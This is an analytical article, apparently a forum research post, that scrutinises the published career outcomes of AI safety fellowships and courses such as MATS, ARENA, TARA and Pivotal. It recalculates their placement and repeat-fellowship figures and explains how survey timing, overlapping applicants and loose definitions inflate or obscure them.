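The rates for MATS, ARENA and Pivotal add up to about 15%. Someone who applies to all three would have that chance of getting into at least one only if all three programs had the same applicants and nobody got more than one offer.

Suppose two programs each have 1,000 applicants and make 50 offers, so each would report a 5% offer rate. If the applicants are 2,000 different people, 5% of them get an offer. If the same 1,000 people apply to both, 10% get an offer when the programs choose different people, and 5% do when both choose the same 50.

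MATS had 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 and made 126 offers. Applicants could pick several tracks, so the track totals add up to 3,465 applicants and 186 offers, which overstates the number of successful applicants by almost half.

Some people apply to several programs. The applicant who spent 22 hours on MATS applied to seven and got offers from SPAR, ERA and Astra (a research fellowship at the Constellation centre in Berkeley). They accepted Astra and turned down a final interview with LASR Labs. Astra reused their references and coding-test score from MATS, which makes it easy to apply to both. This person counts as seven applicants and three successes in the programs' own statistics, but took only one full-time place. If ERA gave the declined place to someone else, it made two offers to fill one position.

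Rejected applicants also apply again. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post updated in September 2026, compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all the letters encourage people to reapply, and nearly half recommend BlueDot Impact. Some people therefore take an introductory course after a fellowship rejects them, and if they get in the next time, they will look like successful conversions from the course.

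Counting people instead of applications would require programs to match their records. According to the post, a shared database of rejected applicants is in development but isn't public yet. It could show how many different people apply in a year, and how many of those rejected by one program get into another.

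## How many ARENA and MATS participants go on to paid safety jobs?

Across ARENA's fourth to eighth rounds, 22 of the 143 participants (15%) had a confirmed full-time position in AI safety on the last day of their round, and at least half of the 22 had it before the program began. ARENA doesn't seem to have published a count of what the others went on to do. MATS has followed its alumni for longer and claims that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security, a much wider category than salaried jobs. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2024, 78% of respondents were working on AI safety, but no more than 35% reported accepting a job offer after the program.

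### What ARENA participants report on the last day

ARENA asks participants about their job plans at the end of each round.

| Round | Participants | Confirmed full-time position | In a hiring process | Applying | Planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, autumn 2024 | 33 | 4 | no separate count | 24, with those planning to | counted with those applying |
| Fifth, spring 2025 | 28 | 8 | no separate count | 13 | 6 |
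| Sixth, autumn 2025 | 27 | 4 | at least 2 | 15 | 8 |
| Seventh, winter 2026 | 29 | none reported | 4 | 14 | 10 or 11 |
| Eighth, summer 2026 | 26 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Some of the rows don't add up to the number of participants. In the fourth round, ARENA reported plans for only 28 of the 33 participants. The groups for the sixth round overlap. ARENA counted 23 people who were applying or planning to apply, and three of the other four already had offers, so the fourth person with an offer was among the 23. For the seventh round, ARENA said 11 people were planning to apply, but a total it gave elsewhere implies 10. Ten is probably right, because the row then adds up to 29 with the participant who worked on alignment part-time and didn't want to go full-time.

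The eighth round has the clearest figures because ARENA put each of the 26 finishers in exactly one group. The person missing from the table was going into an adjacent field, the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity.

All six people with confirmed jobs in that round had arranged them before ARENA started. The same was mostly true of the fifth round, and ARENA said that people with offers had come largely to get better at work they were about to do. If "mostly" means at least five of that round's eight, then at least 11 of the 22 positions across the five rounds were arranged before the program. At most 11 of the 143 participants (8%) could therefore have found a full-time position during it. The real number may well be lower, because the sixth round's four include people continuing in work they already had.

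Not all of the 22 had paid safety jobs. The eight in the fifth round were mainly research scientists or doctoral students, and ARENA counted a doctorate in AI safety as full-time work in the field.

The number of confirmed positions seems to depend mostly on whom ARENA admits. The fifth round included eight alignment researchers, and the eighth included eight people from safety jobs, independent research or other fellowships. Those two rounds had the most confirmed positions. The seventh had three safety researchers and no confirmed positions. The sixth fits this pattern less well, with one alignment researcher and four positions. The teaching can't explain the rise from zero to six between the seventh and eighth rounds, because all six offers came before the eighth round began.

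ARENA reports that one participant in the sixth round found a part-time safety role through the program and at least two others entered recruitment processes because of it. One person in the seventh round and two in the eighth were in hiring processes that came from being at ARENA or at the London Initiative for Safe AI, the shared office where ARENA takes place. ARENA calls the two in the eighth round "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither had a job yet.

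### What a last-day survey can show

ARENA surveyed participants on the last day, while everyone was still there, and reached all 29 participants in the seventh round and all 26 finishers in the eighth. A survey sent a year later would probably reach fewer of them, and the people it missed might be the ones who had given up.

A last-day survey is also a reasonable way to measure intentions. In all five rounds, participants were more confident at the end than at the start that AI safety was the right field for them. Confidence rose most in the eighth round, from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10, and 18 of the 26 participants who finished said their career goals had shifted at least partly.

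Two participants in the fourth round instead became less sure. ARENA counted this as a useful result because they had tested their fit cheaply, but a commenter argued that five weeks with all expenses paid is not particularly cheap compared with a hackathon.

However, participants' intentions are weak evidence that they will get safety jobs. ARENA favours applicants who are likely to work on AI safety, so it isn't surprising that 25 of the 26 finishers in the eighth round had or wanted a safety role. Participants were also answering questions from staff they had spent weeks with and clearly liked, which may have encouraged optimistic answers.

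Timing is a bigger problem, because five weeks is rarely long enough to apply for a job and get an offer. ARENA's eighth round lasted 33 days, and choosing its participants took 38 days after applications closed. Someone who decided during the course to change careers would almost certainly appear in the table as "applying" or "planning to apply", even if they later got a job.

A commenter on the fourth report called it impressive to get four people through full hiring processes in four weeks, and asked whether the employers were based in the same office. ARENA had described the four as moving into jobs quickly after the course, and had cited "4/33 immediate transitions" when asked about cost-effectiveness. According to the commenter, Open Philanthropy had funded the round with £245,895. That would be about £7,500 per participant and £61,000 per transition, but the cost per transition means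 little if some of the four already had an offer when they arrived, as people did in later rounds.

Over the five rounds, 113 of the 143 participants (79%) were in a hiring process, applying or planning to apply on their last day. The share of all participants who ended up in full-time positions could therefore be anywhere from 15%, if none of the 113 got a job, to 94%, if all of them did.

### What happened to ARENA alumni later

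ARENA's own evidence on later careers is a list of destinations. When it advertised the seventh round, ARENA said that alumni had gone on to MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal, had become safety engineers at Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, and had started their own organisations. MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal are research fellowships, so those alumni were still in training. The list shows that some alumni get safety jobs, but not how many, since it would be accurate even if only one person had gone to each place.

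ARENA is in touch with at least some of the alumni it would need to count to measure how many go on to safety jobs. Since the fifth round, it has arranged one-to-one conversations between participants and alumni who now work in AI safety, some of whom return to teach. One fifth-round participant, who had a doctorate from University College London, was a researcher at Google DeepMind by the time she gave a guest lecture in the sixth round. But she was not a typical participant, since she had also lectured on reinforcement learning during her own round.

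*Where do AI safety fellows go?* used public profiles to identify seven fellows who had moved directly between ARENA and MATS, in either direction. At least one MATS alumnus is known to have done ARENA afterwards. Seven is small compared with the 218 MATS alumni in the dataset, but it is probably an undercount because people often leave shorter courses off their profiles.

### TARA, a part-time course with a later follow-up

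The closest thing to follow-up data on ARENA participants comes from the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), which teaches ARENA's curriculum part-time. Its first cohort met in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays from March to May 2025. TARA is meant for people who can't leave a job, a degree or a family for a full-time course abroad.

*Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are*, written by TARA's organisers, reports that the programme accepted 21 of 46 applicants to the cohort and that 19 finished. Each participant paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back for attending at least ten sessions and completing a project, which may help explain why so few dropped out. All 19 finishers answered the final survey.

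At that point, one participant had accepted a place on a research program, and three had part-time safety roles they got through their course projects. These four made up 21% of the 19 finishers and 19% of those who started. Nobody was reported to have a full-time safety job. The organisers thought they had given people too little support after the course and should have steered them towards firmer next steps.

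Outcomes look much better after a year. *Zac Broeren's Quick takes*, an advertisement for a later round, reported that 60% of surveyed 2025 graduates (9 of the 15 tracked) had secured "a fellowship or AI safety role within a year".

If all 15 came from the first cohort, the lowest possible rate is 9 of its 19 finishers (47%). That assumption is uncertain. Broeren also reported that 95% of participants were very or extremely satisfied with how TARA was managed, compared with 100% in the first cohort, so some of the results must include later participants. Including a second group of 2025 graduates would make the denominator larger and the minimum rate lower.

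The 60% also includes graduates who won a place at MATS, and Broeren doesn't report them separately from those with salaried jobs. It may include people in part-time roles too, as the first cohort's results did. So the share with a full-time paid safety role could be well below 60%.

Even so, the rise from 21% at the end of the course to roughly 50% a year later suggests how much a last-day survey can miss. ARENA would probably do at least as well as TARA on the same measure, because it accepted 6% of applicants in its latest round, compared with TARA's 46%, and many ARENA participants already have some experience in the field. But this is a guess based on 15 people, and the rate would combine jobs and fellowships.

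### What MATS knows about its alumni

MATS has published more, but its figures come from different groups and count different things.

| Date of figure | Group | Working on AI safety | Salaried safety jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid 2024 | 72 respondents from the first four programs | 78% | 49% at most, including interns |
| December 2024 | 18 respondents from the spring 2024 extension | 61% full-time, 22% partly | between 1 and 3 people (6–17%), plus a founder |
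| Third quarter of 2025 | 106 respondents from cohorts since 2023 | about 95% at "AI safety" organisations | unclear, because categories overlap |
| 2026 | all alumni, then graduates before 2026 | about 80%, then 75% | not separated |

The figures for people working on AI safety are fairly similar, except in the 2025 survey. The figures for salaried jobs vary much more, and the best-known MATS figure provides little information about salaried employment.

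### The 2024 survey

The 78% is 56 of the 72 people who answered MATS's survey of alumni from its first four programs. About 35 of the 56 (49% of respondents) were working or interning on alignment or control, and about 21 (29%) were doing independent research.

The 49% who were working or interning are a mixed group. When a commenter asked whether it included safety staff at AI companies, MATS replied that it generally did. Respondents described work ranging from a place on the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, to co-founding a company that sells a safety product. One was a postdoctoral researcher on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. MATS doesn't report how many of the 35 had a contract, a stipend or a doctoral place.

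The questions about job applications give a second estimate. At most about 25 people, or 35% of respondents, reported accepting an offer since MATS. Some of these jobs may not have been in AI safety, but the count also leaves out people who returned to a safety job they already had.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that about a third of respondents had found a job since MATS, which is less than half of the 78%. The survey also suggests that many alumni were not yet settled. When MATS asked what support would help, 39% (about 28 people) said job recommendations, slightly more than the maximum number who could have reported accepting an offer.

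The 29% doing independent research were probably living on grants, savings or both, and a six-month grant is much less secure than a job.

MATS also reported that 1.4% of respondents (one person) worked on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful. It originally published 7% (five people), but corrected the figure because two of the five had not finished the program in the period covered and another two had answered after the cut-off date.

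MATS still lists three alumni in this group for transparency. It describes one as working on the pretraining team at Anthropic, one on "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, and one on safety-boosting startups at an incubator. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. Only one of the three is plainly a capabilities job, and MATS notes that some people on safety teams ticked both boxes.

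Counting the two late answers would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS reasonably argued that this would be misleading because it had left out other late answers too. The true rate for all alumni could still be higher than either number, since people who had left safety for capabilities work might be less likely to answer a safety program's survey. With groups this small, four people were enough to move the rate from 7% to 1.4%.

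### Five months after the extension

The most useful MATS data on employment come from a much smaller group. In spring 2024, 50 fellows applied to continue their research in an extension that ran from April to July, after the main program, and MATS accepted 36. They needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and outside funding, generally a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy.

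MATS interviewed or surveyed 18 of the 36 about five months later, in December 2024. It found that 61% (11 people) worked full-time on AI safety, 22% (4) did some safety work, and the remaining 17% (3) did none. It also broke the group down by type of work:

| Situation in December 2024 | Share of 18 respondents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| Doctorate | 22% | 4 |
| No employment | 17% | 3 |
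| Technical safety organisation | 6% | 1 |
| Building skills in industry, outside safety | 6% | 1 |

This leaves out three people. One is probably the fellow who co-founded Decode Research, a safety organisation. It is less clear what the other two were doing. Elsewhere in the same retrospective, MATS says that about 17% (3 people) found work at "established orgs". If those are all safety organisations, three people had a salaried safety job rather than one, and the numbers add up to 18. But one respondent had joined a leading AI company in a technical role unrelated to safety, and MATS may have counted that company as an established organisation.

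Between one and three of the 18 (6% to 17%) therefore had a salaried safety job. Most of the group were still doing safety research, 11 of them full-time. At least seven of those 11 must have been doing independent research or a doctorate, even if the 11 included the founder and all three employees.

In a separate survey of 16 MATS fellows at the end of the extension, nearly all wanted to join an existing organisation as their first or second choice. MATS found no clear case of a person who planned to join a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models) and succeeded. One person who wanted a job at a safety organisation got one, and credited MATS with it. Two others carried out their plan to start or continue a doctorate.

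This is worse than one might expect from a selected group. The fellows had mentors who vouched for them, a funder willing to pay for their work, and up to seven months of research experience, including the main program. About 75% had published their research in some form.

This result is limited evidence, though, because only half of the group took part in the follow-up, and each respondent accounts for almost six percentage points. Five months is also short for an academic or company hiring cycle, and some of the independent researchers had probably planned to continue for longer. In one place, MATS describes the same results as coming "three months after the program", although July to December is five months. The results are also from 2024, when there were fewer safety jobs than there are now.

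### The 2025 survey

A larger alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 should settle whether employment improved. It had 123 respondents, and MATS's unsigned analysis uses 106 of them, all from cohorts that began in summer 2023 or later. If MATS sent the survey to all of the roughly 450 people who had taken part by that quarter of 2025, a little over a quarter of them replied.

Converting the percentages for each cohort back into people gives the following totals.

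| Reported by alumni | People | Share of 106 |
|---|---|---|
| Work at an AI safety organisation | 101 | 95% |
| Work at a frontier lab | 86 | 81% |
| Have received funding since MATS | 49 | 46% |

The first two numbers can't both describe where people work unless at least 81 of the 106 respondents are at employers that count as both an AI safety organisation and a frontier lab. Anthropic might count as both, but it is very unlikely that three quarters of the respondents work there or somewhere similar.

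The commentary doesn't match the table either. It puts the share of respondents working at a safety nonprofit or company at 50% to 80% or more in each cohort, while the table gives 83% to 100%.

The survey's frontier lab figure looks even stranger next to the 2024 follow-up. The table lists all four respondents whose latest cohort was the spring 2024 extension as working at a frontier lab. In December 2024, MATS had interviewed or surveyed half of that cohort and found one person at such a company. It would be a large change, but four people could have been hired in the nine months between the follow-up and the survey, especially if alumni who had found such jobs were more likely to reply.

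The survey also included some people too early to measure their job outcomes. Going by MATS's numbering, the last two cohorts in the table are the summer 2025 program and its extension. They make up 33 of the 106 respondents (31%), and in the third quarter of 2025 they were still in the program or had only just left it. The table nevertheless lists nearly all of them at safety organisations and 31 at frontier labs. Perhaps they named their mentor's employer, or the analysis counted their fellowship placements as jobs. Excluding them doesn't help much, because 55 of the other 73 (75%) are also listed at frontier labs.

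The funding column is more believable, and it shows how common grants are. In the three oldest cohorts, 18 of 20 respondents had received funding after MATS, compared with 7 of 33 in the two newest. Fellows in the spring 2024 extension had received funding almost by definition, since they had to find their own to take part. But the column doesn't show respondents' current source of income. Someone with a grant in 2024 and a salary in 2025 would count under both headings.

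The survey therefore shows, at most, that the vast majority of alumni who reply to MATS are still connected to the field, as the 2024 surveys had already suggested, so the 95% is not a placement rate.

### The newest figures

When it advertised its summer 2026 round, MATS said that it had supported 446 fellows over four years, that around 10% of alumni had co-founded AI safety startups, and that 80% of alumni were working in AI safety or security. MATS has since replaced the 80% figure with 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026.

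If the 75% applies to about 446 people, that is roughly 335. The base could be somewhat different, because MATS may not count every fellow as a graduate. The 75% probably comes from looking people up rather than from a survey. In 2024, MATS told the commenter who asked about AI companies that its survey data were incomplete and that it was researching where each alumnus had ended up, since this was usually public.

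The 75% figure is better than the 80% because it leaves out the 2026 graduates, who include most of the people still on a MATS extension. Doing safety research on an extension isn't evidence that someone can find work without MATS.

Neither figure separates salaried jobs from grants or doctorates. If the mix were the same as among the 2024 respondents, the 75% would split into about 47% working or interning at an organisation, perhaps including doctoral students, and 28% researching independently. The share with jobs has probably risen since then because there are more safety employers, but MATS has also been training many more people who compete for those jobs. A plausible guess for 2026, based on old data, is that between a third and a half of graduates have salaried safety jobs.

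The founders, about 45 people (10% of 446), are hard to classify because they have a paid safety role only if their organisation has raised enough money to pay them. A placement rate also counts each founder as one person, however many people they later employ. MATS names Apollo Research among the startups its alumni co-founded, and ARENA lists it among its own alumni's employers.

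## Do fellows take a job next, or another fellowship?

Most fellows don't go on to a second fellowship. Christopher Clay looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships on LinkedIn for *Where do AI safety fellows go?* and found that 72 of them (11%) had later done another fellowship. He roughly estimated that 80% of alumni were working in AI safety. It's less clear how many had a salaried job, because the programs' own figures, which range from "over 35%" to 90%, count different outcomes.

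### Clay's dataset

Clay chose "late-stage" fellowships, meaning those he thought could lead directly to a job. Besides MATS, ERA and Pivotal, he included GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), Apart Labs, PIBBSS, Talos Network and Tarbell. PIBBSS looks for experienced researchers, while Talos Network and Tarbell put more weight on placing people than on research. Clay admits the selection was somewhat arbitrary.

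He went through LinkedIn profiles by hand and could only find people who mention their fellowship there. He guessed that these were between a third and half of all alumni, which roughly matches the programs' own totals. He found 218 MATS fellows, 49% of the 446 that MATS counted; 67 from Pivotal, 52% of its 129 alumni; and 84 from ERA, at most 42% of its 200 or more.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before | Did another after |
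|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos Network | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| Tarbell | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 0 |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 |
| All | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

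In total, 139 people (21.5%) did at least one other fellowship. Since 80 and 72 add up to 152, about 13 people must have done one before and one after.

The rows add up to 665 profiles rather than 647, presumably because some people appear under two programs. But at least five people who went through IAPS must be missing from its row, because Clay found nine people who had moved directly between GovAI and IAPS, while only four of the 12 IAPS fellows in his table did any other fellowship. The total is probably more reliable than the rows, particularly those with few people.

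### ERA and MATS

ERA fellows were about three times as likely as MATS fellows to do another fellowship afterwards. The gap is too wide to be chance, because if the profiles were a random sample, the margins of error would put ERA at 13% or more and MATS at 11% or less.

Clay concludes that ERA works as an earlier "feeder" program, and finds this a little surprising because ERA is about as competitive as most of the others. There were 13 moves between ERA and GovAI and 6 between ERA and MATS, which would be most of the moves ERA fellows made.

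Another explanation is that MATS fellows don't need to go elsewhere for more time. Most of those who apply for a MATS extension get one, and Clay's table doesn't seem to count an extension as another fellowship. If so, someone who spent a year at MATS would count as having done one fellowship, while someone who did ten weeks at ERA and then three months at MATS would count as a repeat. A commenter who had studied MATS cohorts said that about 10% of each had done MATS before. Those people may also be missing from Clay's figures, because he counted other fellowships.

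Extensions have become common at Pivotal too. In autumn 2025, Pivotal said that 70% of the fellows in its latest cohort who applied for an extension had received funding for up to six months. By April 2026, it put the share at about 90%. If extensions counted, the share of fellows who stay on a stipend after their first program would be well above 11%.

On the technical side, the strongest links were between MATS and SPAR, which shared 13 people, and between MATS and AI Safety Camp, which shared 9. On the governance side, GovAI shared 13 people with ERA, 9 with IAPS and 7 with Talos Network. GovAI is better connected than MATS for its size. Its links in Clay's list of the ten strongest come to 28 for every 100 profiles, compared with 18 for MATS.

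### Why more than 11% will do another fellowship

The 647 profiles include current fellows, who can't have done a later fellowship yet, and recent graduates, who have had little time to do one. Clay doesn't report the size of either group. If a quarter of the 647 were current fellows, the 72 repeats would be 15% of the rest. If another quarter had finished too recently to have started anything else, the repeats would be 22% of the remainder. These quarters are only illustrations, but most of the programs have grown quickly, so a large share of their fellows must be recent. The count also misses some repeats because many people leave their less competitive programs off LinkedIn.

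The timing problem doesn't affect the share of fellows who had done a fellowship before, because earlier fellowships can be counted even for current fellows. That share is 12.4%, and Clay takes this as a sign that fellowships mostly recruit from outside the "standard fellowship stream". The programs' descriptions of their intake fit this. LASR Labs has taken undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked on AI safety. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* says that many of its most impactful fellows came from adjacent fields.

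But the 12.4% shows only that few fellows had visibly worked their way up through other fellowships. The other 87.6% weren't necessarily new to AI safety. Clay's links include SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA, so he seems to have counted part-time programs and bootcamps when people listed them. He probably didn't count introductory courses, and a person could easily have done two of those and a doctorate before MATS.

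### How many were working in AI safety

Clay's 80% comes from a dataset he built for an earlier summer project. He used AI tools to extract the information, then judged for himself whether each person worked in AI safety. He warns that he did this very quickly and that the result is "directional". He also found that most of those working in AI safety were at nonprofits.

The 80% figure also has no formal definition. In the comments on *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Clay pointed out that MATS reported a similar proportion, 78%, but he agreed it would be surprising if all nine programs did as well as MATS. The two figures aren't independent, since a third of his profiles are MATS fellows. The MATS figure is also loosely defined, because it includes independent researchers.

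Current fellows could also inflate the figure. If they were a quarter of the group and Clay counted all of them as working in AI safety, the rate for the rest would be 73%. Nobody knows what the people he couldn't find are doing. One commenter suspected that the missing MATS alumni had mostly left for other fields, where the MATS name means less to employers, though some could be senior people who had stopped listing it to get fewer cold messages.

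Another commenter asked how many fellows now work for the companies building the most advanced AI. Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. This figure can include people in policy, security and product jobs, so it doesn't measure how many fellows make AI more powerful. It is higher than the 1.4% of MATS's survey respondents who reported working on capabilities, as you would expect for a broader category.

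### Too few jobs, or a slow transition?

More than a tenth of fellows do another fellowship, which Clay didn't find "enormously efficient". None of the nine fellowships is designed to be much more senior than most of the others, so fellows probably learn less from a second one than from the first. Repeat fellows also take up places in programs that reject more than nine in ten applicants. One worry is that people do another fellowship because they can't get a salaried job. A commenter wondered how many return mainly for the money and would be better off with a grant.

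Other commenters thought the number was fine. One described a fellowship as career transition funding plus mentorship, and expected the transition to take some people about three months and others six. The commenter with the MATS figures compared repeat fellows to undergraduates who do several internships before graduating.

One commenter on Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp described leaving a job and spending four months learning the skills and working on a camp project, while also taking an introductory course. They then did MATS and its extension. When they wrote the comment, they had been doing independent research for about a year and had funding for another eight and a half months. They seem to regard this as a successful start in the field, though a critic would see it as roughly two years without an employer.

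Clay's numbers fit a slow transition slightly better than a shortage of jobs. If a shortage kept people moving from one fellowship to the next, many would have done three or more, but only about 13 of the 647 (2%) had done one both before and after the fellowship Clay looked at. Fellows also tend to move to more senior programs, as with ERA, which is what you would expect if they were still building up to a job. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* profiles a 2023 fellow who later became a research scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft, although ERA naturally picks good examples.

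This doesn't mean that there are enough jobs, because fellows who can't find one may live on grants or go back to their old careers, and neither counts as a repeat fellowship. It would help to know whether people applied for jobs before taking a second fellowship, and whether they had a job a year after it. Clay says his dataset could show what share of alumni are still in AI safety after one, two and three years.

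### What the other programs report

Arb Research's assessment is the most carefully documented, though it isn't fully independent because Arb's directors are alumni of AI Safety Camp, as Arb discloses. Arb tracked 101 people from the fourth to sixth camps, which ran online and took place long enough before the assessment's publication in January 2024 for results to show. Of these, 21 had no publications before the camp and at least one on AI or AI safety afterwards, not counting their camp project. Arb then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left 8 people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed careers.

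Counting publications misses people who went into policy or operations, and includes people who published a paper but never found a job. The survey covered more kinds of work, and 17 of the 24 people who answered (71%) said they worked in AI safety or had side projects in it. The organisers' list, which covers all the camps, has 22 jobs and at least 13 founders. If the 249 people in the survey's denominator were all the participants, and nobody is on the list twice, 9% would have found jobs, or at least 14% including the founders.

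The only outcome figure for SPAR is Kairos's count of about 80 people in full-time safety roles, which also covers its support for student organisers and its other programs. A third-party copy of the Kairos website lists more than 800 people supported through SPAR and more than 120 organisers, which puts the share in such roles at about 9%. This estimate is rough, because the copy dates from around autumn 2025 and the count of 80 from 2026. It is also early, since more than a third of the 800 had only just started (the autumn 2025 round had 309 participants). SPAR is part-time and remote, and many participants are probably students who don't plan to take a job soon.

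Three programs report much higher rates. LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. It gave the same figure in its autumn 2025, summer 2026 and winter 2027 calls for applications. At least one new cohort probably graduated between the first and last of these calls, so either the rate held steady or LASR Labs didn't recalculate it.

The 2025 call said that "many more" alumni had continued with their supervisors or were doing doctorates, as if they were in addition to the 90%. But only 10% were left, which can't have been many people. The later calls say "many", which suggests that the 90% includes them and so counts everyone who stayed in the field, whether or not they had a job.

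Constellation says that over 80% of Astra's first cohort are now working full-time in AI safety roles. Of these figures, this one comes closest to measuring how many fellows get a paid safety role. The follow-up was long, because Constellation scheduled the first round for January to April 2024 and was advertising the 80% well over a year later. In April 2026, bruce (2026) wrote in *Astra Fellowship* that 80% of the cohort "landed" such roles after the program, which would also count people who have since left them. Neither source gives the cohort's size or the number of fellows who already had a safety job when they arrived.

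Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts of its own program later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. This is lower than the 80% and 90% figures, but it is probably the most reliable of the three because Anthropic knows whom it hired and the outcome is a specific job at one employer. The share working in safety at any organisation must be higher, since Anthropic says it has supported "many more" fellows to work elsewhere.

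Anthropic doesn't give the number of fellows in past cohorts. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, including recent fellows, so the 35% represents roughly 70 people at most. Anthropic planned its first cohort for 10 to 15 fellows, so most of the evidence must come from people who finished fairly recently. The program is also partly a four-month job trial in which Anthropic's own researchers watch a candidate work, which other fellowships can't offer.

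GovAI, ERA and Pivotal name employers of their former fellows but don't report what share of fellows take jobs. GovAI's annual report for 2025 lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK's AI Security Institute as destinations, and GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* mentions governments, leading AI companies and think tanks. GovAI reported in 2024 that applications to its main fellowship had grown more than 100-fold in three years. Selection has therefore changed a lot, and the careers of early fellows may be a poor guide to those of recent ones.

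ERA names 27 alumni and their employers, or at most 13% of its fellows. It calls the list a selection, and the list is out of date, since the fellow who now works at Microsoft still appears under GovAI. In 2023, ERA said it was evaluating its impact and might publish the results, but it doesn't seem to have published them. Pivotal includes other fellowships among its fellows' destinations. It named Anthropic's in April 2026, and MATS, IAPS and GovAI in an earlier call, so Pivotal treats as a success what Clay would call a repeat.

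| Program | Published outcome | Share of whom | Date | Who counted | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 7.9% plausibly moved into safety research | 101 people from camps 4–6 | January 2024 | outside assessor hired by the camp | jobs that don't involve publishing |
| SPAR | about 80 in full-time safety roles, including its operator's other programs | not stated | 2026 | program staff, helped by an AI agent | SPAR's part of the 80, number of participants |
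| GovAI | some employers named | not stated | 2025 | program staff | any count of alumni or jobs |
| ERA | 27 people named with employers | over 200 fellows | undated | program staff | everyone else, current employers |
| Pivotal | some destinations named | 129 alumni | April 2026 | program staff | number at each destination |
| LASR Labs | 90% in AI safety or security | alumni of previous cohorts | 2025–2026 | program staff | number of alumni, jobs separate from doctorates |
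| Astra | 80% or more in full-time safety roles | first cohort, 2024 | 2025–2026 | program staff | cohort size, who already had such a role |
| Anthropic Fellows | over 35% hired by Anthropic for safety work | fellows from past cohorts | autumn 2026 | the employer | number in past cohorts, jobs elsewhere |

The three high rates all come from pages that invite people to apply. A program with a poor record has no reason to advertise it, so the programs that publish a rate probably do better than those that only name employers. OpenAI will have nothing to report for a while because its pilot fellowship runs until February 2027.

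The same job can also count for several programs. Constellation runs Astra alongside Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellowships, and some of its mentors take part through those fellowships. Someone who went from Pivotal to Anthropic's fellowship and then to a job at Anthropic would count as a success for both.

IAPS published the background and next step of all 12 fellows in its first fellowship, which ended in October 2024. Each fellow accounts for about eight percentage points of any result, but because the data cover everyone, there is no need to guess what missing fellows did.

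## Where do people drop out between training and a job?

Many of the people missing from the job figures are probably still working on AI safety, or trying to. MATS sorted only one group by what people were doing, and it reached just half of that group. Ten were doing independent research or doctorates, and only one or two had clearly moved to other work. Employers say they have plenty of junior applicants but can't find enough experienced researchers, managers and generalists. Nobody seems to have published the rate at which people leave the field after holding a safety job.

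### Four fates in one number

A drop-off figure can include people who are still applying, people in further study or on short grants, people who have gone to other work, and people nobody could trace. Someone who is still applying may have a job in six months, and a doctoral student may be doing the research the program hoped for. A person who now helps make AI systems more powerful has left AI safety, and many in the field would call that worse than leaving for an unrelated job. An untraced person could be in any of the other groups or have a safety job.

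MATS's follow-up of its spring 2024 extension comes closest to separating them. The table regroups the results and adds the fellows MATS didn't reach.

| Situation in December 2024 | People | Share of all 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research or doctorate | 10 | 28% |
| No employment | 3 | 8% |
| Safety organisation, as employee or founder | 2 | 6% |
| Industry, outside safety | 1 | 3% |
| Replied, but situation unclear | 2 | 6% |
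| Not reached | 18 | 50% |

If the goal is a job at a safety organisation, 34 of the 36 (94%) count as drop-off, because only the employee and the founder are known to have one. But the 34 include the 18 people MATS didn't reach and the ten who were still doing research. MATS also doesn't say whether the three without employment were looking for work, so even this source doesn't fully separate out the people who were still applying.

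Other sources distinguish fewer outcomes. ARENA separates people who are applying from those who plan to, but only on the last day of the course. Clay's LinkedIn search can find a second fellowship, but a profile rarely shows a failed job search. Kairos looked only for people in full-time safety roles, so it groups everyone else together. MATS and Clay provide rough figures for how many people do work that may advance AI capabilities. MATS's figure is 1.4% of survey respondents, and Clay's is the 4.5% who work at leading AI companies outside safety teams.

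"Still applying" is also a temporary state. *On failing to get EA jobs* (EA is effective altruism, a movement that funds and staffs much of AI safety) is an anonymous account by someone who had applied mainly for safety jobs and internships, gotten none, and mostly been rejected in the first round. A June 2024 update reports about nine more rejections and three acceptances. A follow-up survey taken a few months earlier would have counted this person as drop-off.

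### Experienced people who try to get in

In 2026, a team studying how people in operations, management and similar work enter AI safety published two forum articles. For the second, the team interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were seriously trying to enter the field, and seven people who lead organisations or match candidates with jobs. The 18 professionals averaged 15 years' experience, in fields such as technology, law, government, healthcare and communications. Most of them came forward after reading the first article, which argued that the route into AI safety was unreliable for people like them.

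Thirteen people called it the most complicated career change they had made. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs, and most reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences. They named several obstacles:

- **Long hiring processes.** One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, with two work tests that took eight hours in total.
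- **Inexperienced assessors.** Eight accounts described interviewers who were still learning how to judge operations or communications work. Some relied heavily on questions written by AI.
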